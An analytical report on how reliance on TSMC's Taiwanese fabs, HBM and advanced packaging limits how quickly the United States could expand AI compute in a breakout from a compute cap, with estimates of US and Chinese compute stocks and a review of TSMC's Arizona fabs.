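# Dependence on Taiwanese chipmaking as a limit on how fast the United States could expand AI compute

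## What breakout capacity is and how an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. American companies design most of the world's accelerators and American data centers house most of them, but nearly all of them pass through factories in Taiwan during production. This dependence matters for arms control as well as trade. If governments agreed to limit AI by limiting computing power, or "compute", a country that left the agreement could immediately use the chips it already had, but it would need new ones to expand further. For the United States, most of those would be made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

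A compute cap is an agreement that limits the computing power states or companies may hold or use for AI. No such cap is in force, though the idea has serious advocates. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI and see controls on specialised chips as one way to maintain it.

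A breakout is when a state departs from the cap, openly or secretly, to advance its AI quickly. The word comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time usually means the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent of one bomb. Barnett and Scher say research is still needed on how long it would take to make AI chips domestically, build a data center, or reach a given level of capability.

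Breakout capacity is the computing power a state could bring to bear within a given time after deciding to break out. Breakout time runs from that decision until the state reaches a stated level of compute or of AI capability. Neither term means much until someone fills in the blank, the number of months in one case and the target in the other. For compute, the relation between them is simple:

$$C(t) = S + A(t)$$

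Here $S$ is the stock of accelerators already installed on the day of the decision, and $A(t)$ covers those that arrive and start work over the next $t$ months. $A(t)$ depends on the flow, the number of accelerators added per month or year. The breakout time for a target $X$ is the first $t$ at which $C(t)$ reaches $X$. If $X$ is no larger than $S$, the hardware is already in place and Taiwan hardly matters, but if $X$ is far above $S$, the breakout time depends almost entirely on the flow. Analysts disagree about how much compute a breakout would need, but that dispute belongs in a discussion of a state leaving an agreed pause.

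The flow of new chips matters so much because most of the existing stock is recent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the compute that existed at the end of the year had been added during it. If a country's compute had been growing at that pace and it had lost access to new chips in January, it would have ended the year with about a third of the compute it could otherwise have had. Growth has stayed fast since. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the accelerators sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. What a state can do therefore depends on its existing stock over a few weeks and on the flow of new chips over a year or two.

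### From design to server

An accelerator begins as a design, usually an American one. Nvidia and AMD design their own, Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, draws on outside firms such as Marvell and Taiwan's Alchip. These companies own no fabs (chip factories) that could make the accelerators, so they send the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. For the leading accelerators, that foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

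In the fab, TSMC builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a silicon disc 12 inches across. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which come from ASML in the Netherlands. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node, and names such as "3-nanometre" are now labels more than measurements. According to Epoch AI in March 2026, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre family, while AMD's MI350 and Google's TPUv7 use 3-nanometre. A finished wafer sells for about $20,000. Workers then test it and cut it into dies, the individual chips. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and one wafer gives dozens of usable accelerator dies.

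These are logic dies, which do the arithmetic but need data fed to them very fast. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies that data from memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the logic. HBM comes mainly from South Korea. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, puts the combined market share of SK Hynix and Samsung at roughly 85%. Micron, an American company, supplies the rest, but its HBM fabs are largely in Taiwan and Japan. HBM also takes up more factory capacity than ordinary memory, requiring three to four times as many memory wafers per gigabyte, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

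Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks so closely that they work as one chip. Most leading accelerators use TSMC's main method, CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), which sets the dies and stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains. A packaging failure is expensive because it can ruin good dies and memory. Almost all of this packaging happens in Taiwan, including, for now, much of the packaging of dies from TSMC's Arizona plant.

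Final testing mostly happens there too. The accelerators then go to companies that mount them on boards and build the boards into servers and racks, with networking, cooling and power supplies. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this, in Taiwan, in Mexico and increasingly in the United States. Server assembly is the step the United States could most easily do at home.

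| Step | Where it mainly happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Years, but already complete for current models |
| Logic wafer fabrication | Taiwan | About 3 to 5 months |
| Wafer test and cutting into dies | Taiwan | 1 to 4 weeks |
| HBM production | South Korea | Runs in parallel; must finish before packaging |
| Packaging, final assembly and test | Taiwan | About 8 weeks |
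| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Further weeks, varying by system |

The fabrication time in the table is a loose industry rule of thumb, but there are better estimates for the later steps. In the methodology for its chip component data, Epoch AI assumes about 10 weeks from finished wafer to shipped accelerator, with a range of 8 to 14. Its March estimate used 16 weeks for the logic die, so these figures are modelling assumptions, not measurements. Adding the fabrication time gives roughly five to eight months from wafer start to finished accelerator.

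An order placed on the first day of a breakout would therefore produce nothing usable for about half a year, even if TSMC cleared its lines to make room. Any chips that arrived sooner would come from the existing pipeline, which is large. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory at manufacturing cost, including $8.8 billion in finished goods and $8.8 billion in work in process. Epoch AI also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s, an older GPU, at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese buyers. A government could redirect finished chips within weeks, but the unfinished ones are a less dependable reserve because most of them would be in Taiwanese fabs and packaging plants.

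### The smallest of three supplies

Every accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and a slot on a packaging line, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose fabs deliver $D$ good dies a month and each accelerator takes $d$ of them, memory makers deliver $H$ stacks and each accelerator takes $h$, and the packaging lines can turn out $P$ good packages. Monthly output is then

$$N = \min\left(\frac{D}{d},\ \frac{H}{h},\ P\right)$$

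In a hypothetical example, each accelerator needs two dies and eight memory stacks. The fabs deliver 200,000 dies a month, enough for 100,000 accelerators. The memory makers deliver 480,000 stacks a month, enough for 60,000 accelerators, and the packaging lines can handle 80,000 accelerators a month.

| | Dies enough for | HBM enough for | Packaging enough for | Accelerators finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
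| Starting point | 100,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | **60,000** |
| Twice the dies | 200,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | **60,000** |
| Twice the HBM | 100,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 | **80,000** |

Doubling the number of dies does not increase accelerator output, and the extra 200,000 dies go into storage. Doubling the memory raises output by only a third, because packaging then becomes the limit. A new American fab increases only the number of dies (the first column).

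Epoch AI concludes that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the main bottlenecks in 2025. It estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. These companies could have outbid phone and laptop makers for more logic dies, but there was little more packaging or HBM to buy. The evidence is stronger for packaging, because the HBM figure is a share of sales rather than capacity. Few products other than accelerators use HBM, so AI companies would buy most of it even if supply were plentiful. Prices are better evidence that memory was scarce. CNAS reports that the prices of some types of ordinary memory, which compete with HBM for the same fabs, rose by more than 600% in 2025.

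The scarcest input changes over time. Packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025, and the shortage eased as TSMC added lines. By May 2026, CNAS judged logic wafers and memory to be the tighter constraints. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* points out that a count of finished chips doesn't show which input is scarce, because two accelerators can differ widely in die size, memory and yield.

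China is the clearest current example of the rule. Goujon and colleagues calculate that even with poor yields and only a quarter of its 7-nanometre capacity devoted to them, China could make enough logic dies for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend accelerators in 2027. With better yields and half the capacity, the figure rises above 6 million. But US export controls bar the sale of HBM to China, and CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has not yet shown that it can make HBM in volume. The supply of HBM will therefore limit how many accelerators China can finish, however many logic dies it makes.

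The formula is an approximate rule for the short run. Stockpiled dies or memory can cover a gap for a while, and a designer can release a version with less memory per chip. Falling back on older chips gives only limited relief, because they need the same supplies. In March 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, pointed to reports that Nvidia had shifted capacity from the H200 to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which needed the same production lines.

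### Taiwan's share of advanced logic

The most commonly quoted figure for dependence on Taiwanese chipmaking is 90%, but sources use it to measure different things. In May 2026, the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* stated, without citing a source, that about 90% of the most advanced logic chips are physically made in Taiwan. In the same week, CNAS gave roughly 90% as the share of the most advanced chips that TSMC fabricates, including at its Arizona plant. Epoch AI uses 90% as its middle value for TSMC's share of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below, with bounds of 85% and 95%. It warns that the commonly quoted 90% may include older 7-nanometre lines.

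These versions differ little because TSMC still does nearly all of its leading-edge work in Taiwan. In May 2026, only one of its six planned Arizona fabs was running. If TSMC made 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips and, to take an invented figure, 5% of those came from Arizona, Taiwan's share would be about 85%. So about 90% is a fair working estimate of Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chip fabrication as of May 2026, with an error of perhaps five points either way. China makes little of the rest. Goujon and colleagues find that TSMC's working capacity below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the capacity that Huawei and its foundry partner SMIC have at 7 nanometres.

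The 90% figure covers phone and laptop processors as well as accelerators, and it excludes packaging. Dependence is heavier for accelerators alone. TSMC makes the logic dies for all four leading American designers, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story about Epoch AI's research, reports that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Because the chips leave from one place, Epoch AI uses customs records to trace where they go.

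### What the United States and China already have

Accelerators differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading. Their capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia GPU most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, so a million TPUv7s, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e.

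The measure uses chips' rated performance, and actual performance can be lower. Most of Epoch AI's intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. The database counts all delivered chips, including any still waiting for a building with power, and does not subtract retired chips.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) around the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies about 22 million. In March 2026, IFP estimated that roughly 75% of the world total was deployed in the United States. Together, these estimates imply that the United States had about 13 to 17 million H100e at the end of 2025, before allowing for error in the world totals.

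China's stock is smaller and much harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). It puts this at about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates 2.8 million (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million). Its total is higher partly because it includes computing power that Chinese firms rent from data centers abroad, which they could lose in a crisis. Estimating from demand does not narrow the range much, because changing the assumed share of chips busy at any moment by one percentage point changes ChinaTalk's result by about 186,000 H100e.

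Smuggling could raise the Chinese figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 4, 2026), an article for the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that including servers and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.1 million of them. That is well above Epoch AI's central estimate but within its interval, and the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of an additional year.

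In the most recent national comparison, from Epoch AI's running collection of findings, *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. That ratio is about seven to one. It would be nearer five to one with ChinaTalk's central figure for China, and about three to one at the top of ChinaTalk's range. *Geopolitics of AI* also puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips, which is higher than its share of compute because its chips are weaker models. The American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Another Epoch AI figure, 7%, compares a single Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with the world's largest, in Tennessee, and does not measure the national ratio.

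Both stocks have grown a good deal since the end of 2025. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the world total will pass 50 million H100e by the end of the year, with about 40 million in the United States and, if China's share stays at 10%, about 5 million in China. These are extrapolations, but shipments so far are consistent with them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* collection, Broadcom delivered roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, adding 2 million H100e of compute. That is about as much as Epoch AI's figures imply all of China had at the end of 2025.

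## The 2026 chip shortage: how quickly Taiwan's output can grow

The 2026 chip shortage gives a fair idea of how fast Taiwan's output can grow when buyers have plenty of money. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on AI infrastructure, and still could not get all the chips they wanted. A government that withdrew from a compute cap would be in much the same position, because it would want more accelerators than TSMC had planned to make and would pay heavily for them.

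In May 2026, CNAS concluded that chips had overtaken electricity as the tightest limit on new AI computing capacity. Through 2024 and 2025, companies had most often run short of power for their data centers. Microsoft still named energy as its main worry in late 2025, but by early 2026 OpenAI's executives named chips. Renting an H100 also cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, which suggests chips were scarce, because computing power normally gets cheaper as better hardware arrives.

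The shortage of logic wafers was worst at N3, the 3-nanometre node TSMC uses to make Google's TPUv7 and Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin. TSMC was using about 70% of its N3 capacity in early 2025. From late 2025 it used close to 100%, and at times more because it was postponing maintenance that the rated capacity allows for. Customers had already booked the next node, N2, through 2028. According to press reports cited by CNAS, TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for extra capacity.

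Nobody has a reliable figure for how far demand exceeded supply. In November 2025 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, put demand for advanced chips at about three times what the company could make. On TSMC's Q2 2026 earnings call, in July, an analyst suggested that demand at 3 nanometres and below was 30% to 50% above supply, and Wei would say only that the gap was "very big". Part of the difference probably comes from double counting. If two cloud companies each expect to win the same customers, both will order chips to serve them. Wei said on the July call that each customer's forecast is honest but that the forecasts are not accurate when combined.

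### Why supply lagged behind demand

TSMC's output in 2026 depended largely on its capital spending several years earlier. Figures from its Q4 2025 earnings call, in January 2026, imply that this spending averaged about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, then fell to about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so TSMC was cutting back just as the companies buying its customers' chips began to build AI capacity. Spending recovered to $40.9 billion in 2025, too late to add much to the wafer supply in 2026.

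The delay is long because the steps must happen in order. TSMC has to secure land, put up the building shell and install utilities before it can fit out the clean rooms and start up the machines, according to Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* (2026). Clean rooms take especially long because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. On TSMC's first-quarter earnings call in April 2026, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. CNAS puts construction alone at two to four years, and sometimes longer. A 2-nanometre fab also costs $25 billion to $35 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026).

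Chipmakers also remembered the pandemic-era shortage and the glut that followed. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in 2020, could not get their places back when sales recovered, and left cars unfinished for lack of parts worth a few dollars. Buyers then placed duplicate orders to be safe, and manufacturers that added capacity to fill those orders ended up with idle plants and heavy losses. Overbuilding is particularly dangerous for a foundry because most of its costs are in the plant and remain when orders disappear. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC.

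Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thinks this caution has become a problem in itself. In *TSMC Risk*, published in January 2026, he calls TSMC the brake on the AI buildout. He accepts that the company is behaving rationally, but argues that it avoids the risk of empty fabs by passing a different risk to its customers, who lose revenue whenever they cannot get chips. Those losses are harder to see than an idle factory, and TSMC does not bear them, so Thompson thinks pleading with it to build more is useless. He argues that only the threat of losing business to Intel or Samsung would change its decision.

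TSMC has answered that it checks demand carefully and cannot expand much faster. Wei spent three or four months questioning the large cloud companies about their finances and their uses of AI, and was satisfied. He also said that the $52 billion to $56 billion TSMC then planned to spend in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, with most of the increase coming in 2028 and 2029. In April he said that TSMC planned its capacity around customers' demand and not around its rivals, but in July he told an analyst that it always considered the competition.

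The spending figures support Thompson's account of how the shortage began, but give less support to the idea that TSMC would stay cautious until it felt threatened by a rival. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and Wei attributed the increase to rising demand and more expensive equipment. Both men agree that a new fab funded today would produce almost no chips for about two years, which matters more than their disagreement to a government that wants more chips quickly.

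### What TSMC could change within months

The quickest gain came from using more of the capacity of existing production lines. Going from 70% to 100% of capacity yields about 43% more wafers from the same plant, and TSMC did this at N3 in less than a year. It can make this gain only once, and any maintenance it postpones must eventually be done.

Throughout 2026 TSMC also converted 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work and shifted some jobs among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. It is closing two older fabs that use smaller wafers to free space for advanced production. These changes avoid the wait for a new building, but each tool converted to 3-nanometre work reduces 5-nanometre capacity, which is still used to make Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

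Switching products is faster still. In March 2026, Nvidia reportedly shifted production from the H200 to Vera Rubin, after regulatory uncertainty had stalled H200 sales to China and OpenAI, Google and other American companies had placed firm orders for the newer chips. Changing wafer production was probably harder than changing the orders, because the H200's logic die is made on TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes and Vera Rubin's on N3. Some of the capacity could presumably move only as TSMC converted tools. The change directed scarce supplies to newer chips and American buyers but did not increase TSMC's capacity.

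The other fast response is to take wafers from another industry. Phone makers used to buy far more advanced wafers than AI companies did, so for years AI companies grew by outbidding them. TSMC's accounts show how far this shift had gone by the third quarter of 2026. Their "high-performance computing" category includes AI accelerators, PC and server processors, and networking chips. Each market's dollar figure is calculated from its share of revenue.

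| | Total revenue | High-performance computing | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quarter of 2025 | $30.5bn | $17.7bn (58%) | $8.8bn (29%) |
| First quarter of 2026 | $35.9bn | $21.9bn (61%) | $9.3bn (26%) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $40.2bn | $26.5bn (66%) | $8.8bn (22%) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $46.7bn | $31.8bn (68%) | $9.8bn (21%) |

The phone makers' share fell by more than a quarter, but they still spent slightly more with TSMC than in 2025. That money probably bought fewer wafers, since the average price of a wafer rose as customers moved to newer nodes. Even so, AI companies seem to have taken most of the growth in output and left phone makers with much of their existing supply.

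TSMC does not allocate the rest of its capacity by price. In June, Wei said that TSMC would not copy the memory makers' sudden 400% price increases, as KrASIA's *TSMC "not afraid of competition" as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck* reported. TSMC prefers to work out allocations with its customers, and says it has no favourites. But CNAS, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less. So 2026 is an imperfect test of what money can do, because TSMC declined to take money that AI companies had. A government might secure capacity that AI companies could not buy, by ordering American phone and computer companies to give up theirs.

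Together, these measures produced modest growth in the number of wafers. The Business Engineer (2026) reports that TSMC shipped the equivalent of 4.34 million wafers in the second quarter of 2026, only 4% more than in the first, while revenue rose 12%. The wafer count includes older nodes, so it understates growth at the leading edge, but it confirms that much of the year's revenue growth came from a shift toward higher-priced products.

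### New fabs, and the position in December 2026

TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth at every quarterly call, from close to 30% in January to 44% in October. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that TSMC kept its investment budget unchanged in October. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, nearly as much as in all of 2025, and needed to spend roughly another $20 billion in the last quarter to reach its target. The midpoint of the 2026 budget range is about 50% above 2025 spending. Capacity will grow by less than that, because tool prices have risen and N2 capacity costs substantially more per unit to build than N3.

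Most of the new construction is in Taiwan. 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report that includes a transcript of the October call, lists 13 fabs and advanced packaging plants that TSMC will build there over the next few years, against five or six overseas. The ones that matter most for accelerators in the near term are at N3, a node TSMC would normally have stopped expanding by now:

| Expansion | Volume production expected |
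|---|---|
| New N3 fab in Tainan | First half of 2027 |
| TSMC's second Arizona fab, its first there at N3 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Further N3 fab in Tainan, announced October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| N3 fab in Japan | 2028 |

TSMC also expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. The last Tainan fab is due 15 to 20 months after its announcement, quicker than Wei's two to three years. TSMC may have prepared the site beforehand, and an established cluster already has power, water and experienced staff. This fab is the best recent example of how fast the company can add one in Taiwan. Equipment could slow the next fabs. In July the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but in October its finance chief described the supply of tools as tight.

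The shortage had almost certainly not eased by December 2026. In April, Wei said he expected supply to stay very tight and gave no date for when it would meet demand. CNAS credits him with saying that this would happen only in 2027, but in the transcript the phrase comes from TSMC's head of investor relations, who was restating an analyst's question. In October, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts as fast as TSMC added capacity. TSMC is shipping more N2 wafers, but these help phones and future processors more than accelerators designed for N3, and the first of the new N3 fabs does not open until 2027.

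### What Washington could gain in the first year

Suppose that in December 2026 the US government decided it needed as many accelerators as possible within twelve months, and suppose Taiwan and TSMC were willing to help. Without new fabs, the government could still change who received the chips and what TSMC made on its existing lines.

Redirecting finished accelerators to the United States would bring the fastest results. The country took about 78% of newly acquired AI compute in the first half of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, so taking all of it would have given it 28% more. American companies design nearly all of these chips, so Washington could do much of this through export controls. It already requires companies that sell H200s to China to certify that the sales will not divert capacity from the American market, though CNAS doubts that anyone can credibly do so while all accelerators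 depend on the same scarce supplies. The real gain would be below 28%, because many of the chips that go abroad end up in data centers that American companies run. Allies would lose the rest.

Taking wafers from phone makers would be slower. TSMC said that accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025 and forecast growth of somewhat over 50% a year, which would make them about a fifth of revenue in 2026, roughly the same as phones. If revenue is a rough guide to wafers, handing half of the phone industry's wafers to accelerator designers would give them about 50% more. None of this would arrive at once, since an accelerator takes some five to eight months to make. If wafer starts rise by a fraction $g$ on the first day and production takes $L$ months, the extra output in the first year, as a share of a normal year's, is

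$$g \times \frac{12 - L}{12}$$

If $g$ is 50%, that is 17% to 29%. Combined with a complete halt to exports, it would give the United States 50% to 65% more new accelerators that year than it would otherwise have received.

That figure is too optimistic, because it assumes that memory and packaging could keep up. AI companies already use over 90% of both, so little could be diverted from other users, and Wei said in July that packaging was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. Most of the extra dies would therefore wait in storage. Many of the wafers would also be on the wrong process, since phone makers are among the first customers for N2 and a chip designed for N3 cannot simply be moved to an N2 line. Wei says it takes two or three years to learn to make full use of a new process in a design. The government's gain would be closer to the 28% from exports. At the recent rate of growth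 in accelerator sales, the industry increases the computing power it produces by that much about every three months.

Nvidia's switch to Vera Rubin offers a further gain that is harder to measure. If every designer stopped making older accelerators, the same memory and packaging lines would produce more computing power. However, much of the industry is already making that change for commercial reasons.

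A government could not get a new fab from Taiwan within the year, however much it paid. The N3 plant due in Tainan in early 2027 would open whether or not there was a breakout, and the US government could at most influence who received its wafers. TSMC sharply increased output in 2025 by filling idle N3 lines, but those lines are now full, so that increase could not be repeated.

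## TSMC's Arizona plant

TSMC has one leading-edge fab outside Taiwan that a US government could use from the first day of a breakout. The fab is on a campus in north Phoenix, Arizona, and makes chips at N4, an improved version of the 5-nanometre process. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it already makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. If it made nothing else, it could supply the logic dies for roughly five million GPUs a year. It supplies fewer because it also makes chips for phone and computer companies. It is still the only fab in production on the campus six and a half years after TSMC announced the project.

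### The fabs and their dates

In May 2020, TSMC planned to build a single $12 billion fab that would make 20,000 wafers a month at 5 nanometres from 2024. It has now started work on five fabs. The company calls the campus Fab 21 and each fab a phase.

| Fab | Process | Construction began | Tool installation | First promised volume date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 (originally N5) | 2021 | From December 2022 | 2024 | Volume production since late 2024 |
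| Second | N3 | December 2022 | From late 2026 | 2026 | Building finished, tools going in, volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16, a later version of N2 | April 2025 | Due from September 2027 | Before 2030 | Under construction |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | April 2026 | No date announced | None | Early construction |
| Fifth | Not announced by TSMC | December 4, 2026 | No date announced | None | Groundbreaking held |

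The first fab began production close to its original schedule. In July 2023 TSMC postponed the start from 2024 to 2025, but Focus Taiwan reports that commercial production began in the fourth quarter of 2024. Its process was also more advanced than the one in the 2020 plan. However, when production began, TSMC's fabs in Taiwan had already been making 3-nanometre chips for about two years.

The second fab is running about a year late. TSMC first promised production in 2026, then delayed it to 2028, and in January 2026 moved it up to the second half of 2027. Wei narrowed that to the third quarter on the October earnings call, 张 reported. The fab will have taken more than four and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, while the newest Tainan fab should take less than two. This comparison exaggerates the difference in building speed, because TSMC spent part of the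 time in Arizona waiting for federal money and for customers.

The third fab has moved faster. TSMC broke ground in April 2025, earlier than planned, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the first tools will arrive in September 2027. Focus Taiwan reported in January that tool installation in the third fab would start in 2026, but that was probably the date for the second. If the third fab, like the second, needs about nine months between first tools and volume production, it will begin volume production around the middle of 2028, though TSMC has not announced such a date.

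Work on the fourth fab and the campus's first packaging plant was in its early stages in April 2026, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). In July, Chen still described the work on the fourth fab as site preparation.

At the fifth fab's groundbreaking, Trump said it would be the first facility to make 1.4-nanometre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC’s Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). That is very unlikely unless he meant the first in the United States. TSMC plans volume production of A14, its 1.4-nanometre process, in 2028. The third Arizona fab will have taken about 29 months from groundbreaking to first tools. At that pace, the fifth would receive tools in spring 2029 and reach volume production in early 2030.

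TSMC may also build elsewhere in the United States. In October Wei said the company had begun to evaluate other sites, including in Texas, and was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any fab it used. Neither a new site nor Terafab could add chips before the later Arizona fabs do.

### How much TSMC has promised to invest

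At the ceremony on December 4, 2026, Wei said that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump said that this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC corrected them within hours, saying that Wei had already announced the $100 billion in July and that its official investment "remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House stood by the $365 billion figure when Reuters asked, and repeated it in a release the next day.

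The correct figure is $265 billion. It is TSMC's money, and the history of the project adds up to that total:

| Date | Planned total | What TSMC added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12bn | First fab |
| December 2022 | $40bn | Second fab |
| April 2024 | More than $65bn | Third fab |
| March 2025 | $165bn | Three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research center |
| July 2026 | $265bn | Four or more further plants |

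The US government made the same calculation in July. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) adds $100 billion twice to an initial $65 billion and gives a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants. Reuters had reported the same number of plants in December, so the supposed further $100 billion did not add any.

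It is less clear how many of the 12 plants will make wafers. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) counts ten fabs and two packaging plants, treating all four July additions as fabs. But Wei told analysts in July that the four or more new plants would include both fabs and packaging.

The total is also a poor guide to how soon chips will arrive. It is more than four times TSMC's entire capital budget for 2026, which also covers spending in Taiwan and Japan. Analysts asked twice on the July call when TSMC would spend the new $100 billion. Wei said the company had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and customers' demand.

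TSMC's larger investment totals have also been politically useful. The proposed federal grants of up to $6.6 billion that TSMC (2024) announced in April 2024 equalled about a tenth of its planned investment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in June 2025 that 4% or less of the investment was more appropriate. By then TSMC had raised its commitment to $165 billion, which lowered the share to about 4% without reducing the grant. The July increase lowered it to 2.5%.

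### What slowed the first fab and sped up the later ones

TSMC blamed the first fab's delay on a lack of skilled workers. Few American construction workers had installed chipmaking tools at this level. TSMC wanted to bring experienced people from Taiwan, but Arizona's building unions objected. They settled in December 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). TSMC reportedly agreed to support a training program, and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad.

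Regulation also took time. In a talk in Taiwan in January 2025, Wei said that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that the project had taken at least twice as long as it would have at home. Where no local rules existed for building a fab, TSMC had to help create them. Wei said this produced 18,000 rules and cost $35 million.

When TSMC postponed its second Arizona fab in January 2024, it cited uncertainty about federal funding as one reason. Congress had passed the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip production, in August 2022, but the Commerce Department did not finalise TSMC's award until November 2024. The award was for up to $11.6 billion in grants and loans.

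Focus Taiwan reports that American customers urged TSMC to bring the second fab forward, and a TSMC executive attributed the schedule change to their AI-related demand. Washington also removed one delay to the third fab. TSMC had discussed faster permitting with the government and received the air permit it needed to start building, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025).

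TSMC probably timed the groundbreaking of its fifth fab partly to meet a tax deadline, though it has not said so. Companies can claim a 35% tax credit on fab investment only if construction begins before December 31, 2026, and TSMC held the ceremony less than four weeks before that date. For a 2-nanometre fab costing $25 billion to $35 billion, the credit could be worth about $9 billion to $12 billion. Unless Congress extends the credit, any further fabs TSMC starts in 2027 or later will cost it considerably more than the first five.

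Labor could become scarce again. TSMC once expected its first three fabs to employ about 6,000 people, and Wei now expects 18,000 new jobs at the enlarged campus. The Congressional Research Service cites an industry projection that 67,000 of the American chip jobs created between 2023 and 2030 will go unfilled. A breakout government could waive permits and pay higher wages, but it could not quickly train people to install and run chipmaking tools.

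### Costs and yields compared with Taiwan

The Phoenix fab works about as well as its counterparts in Taiwan. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, then the head of TSMC's American business, said that its early yields were about four percentage points higher than those of comparable fabs in Taiwan. The Stimson Center also mentions reports of high yields. TSMC has published no detailed figures, and N4 was an easy test because the company's engineers had already spent years improving the process in Taiwan. It will be harder to start up N3 in 2027 and N2 later.

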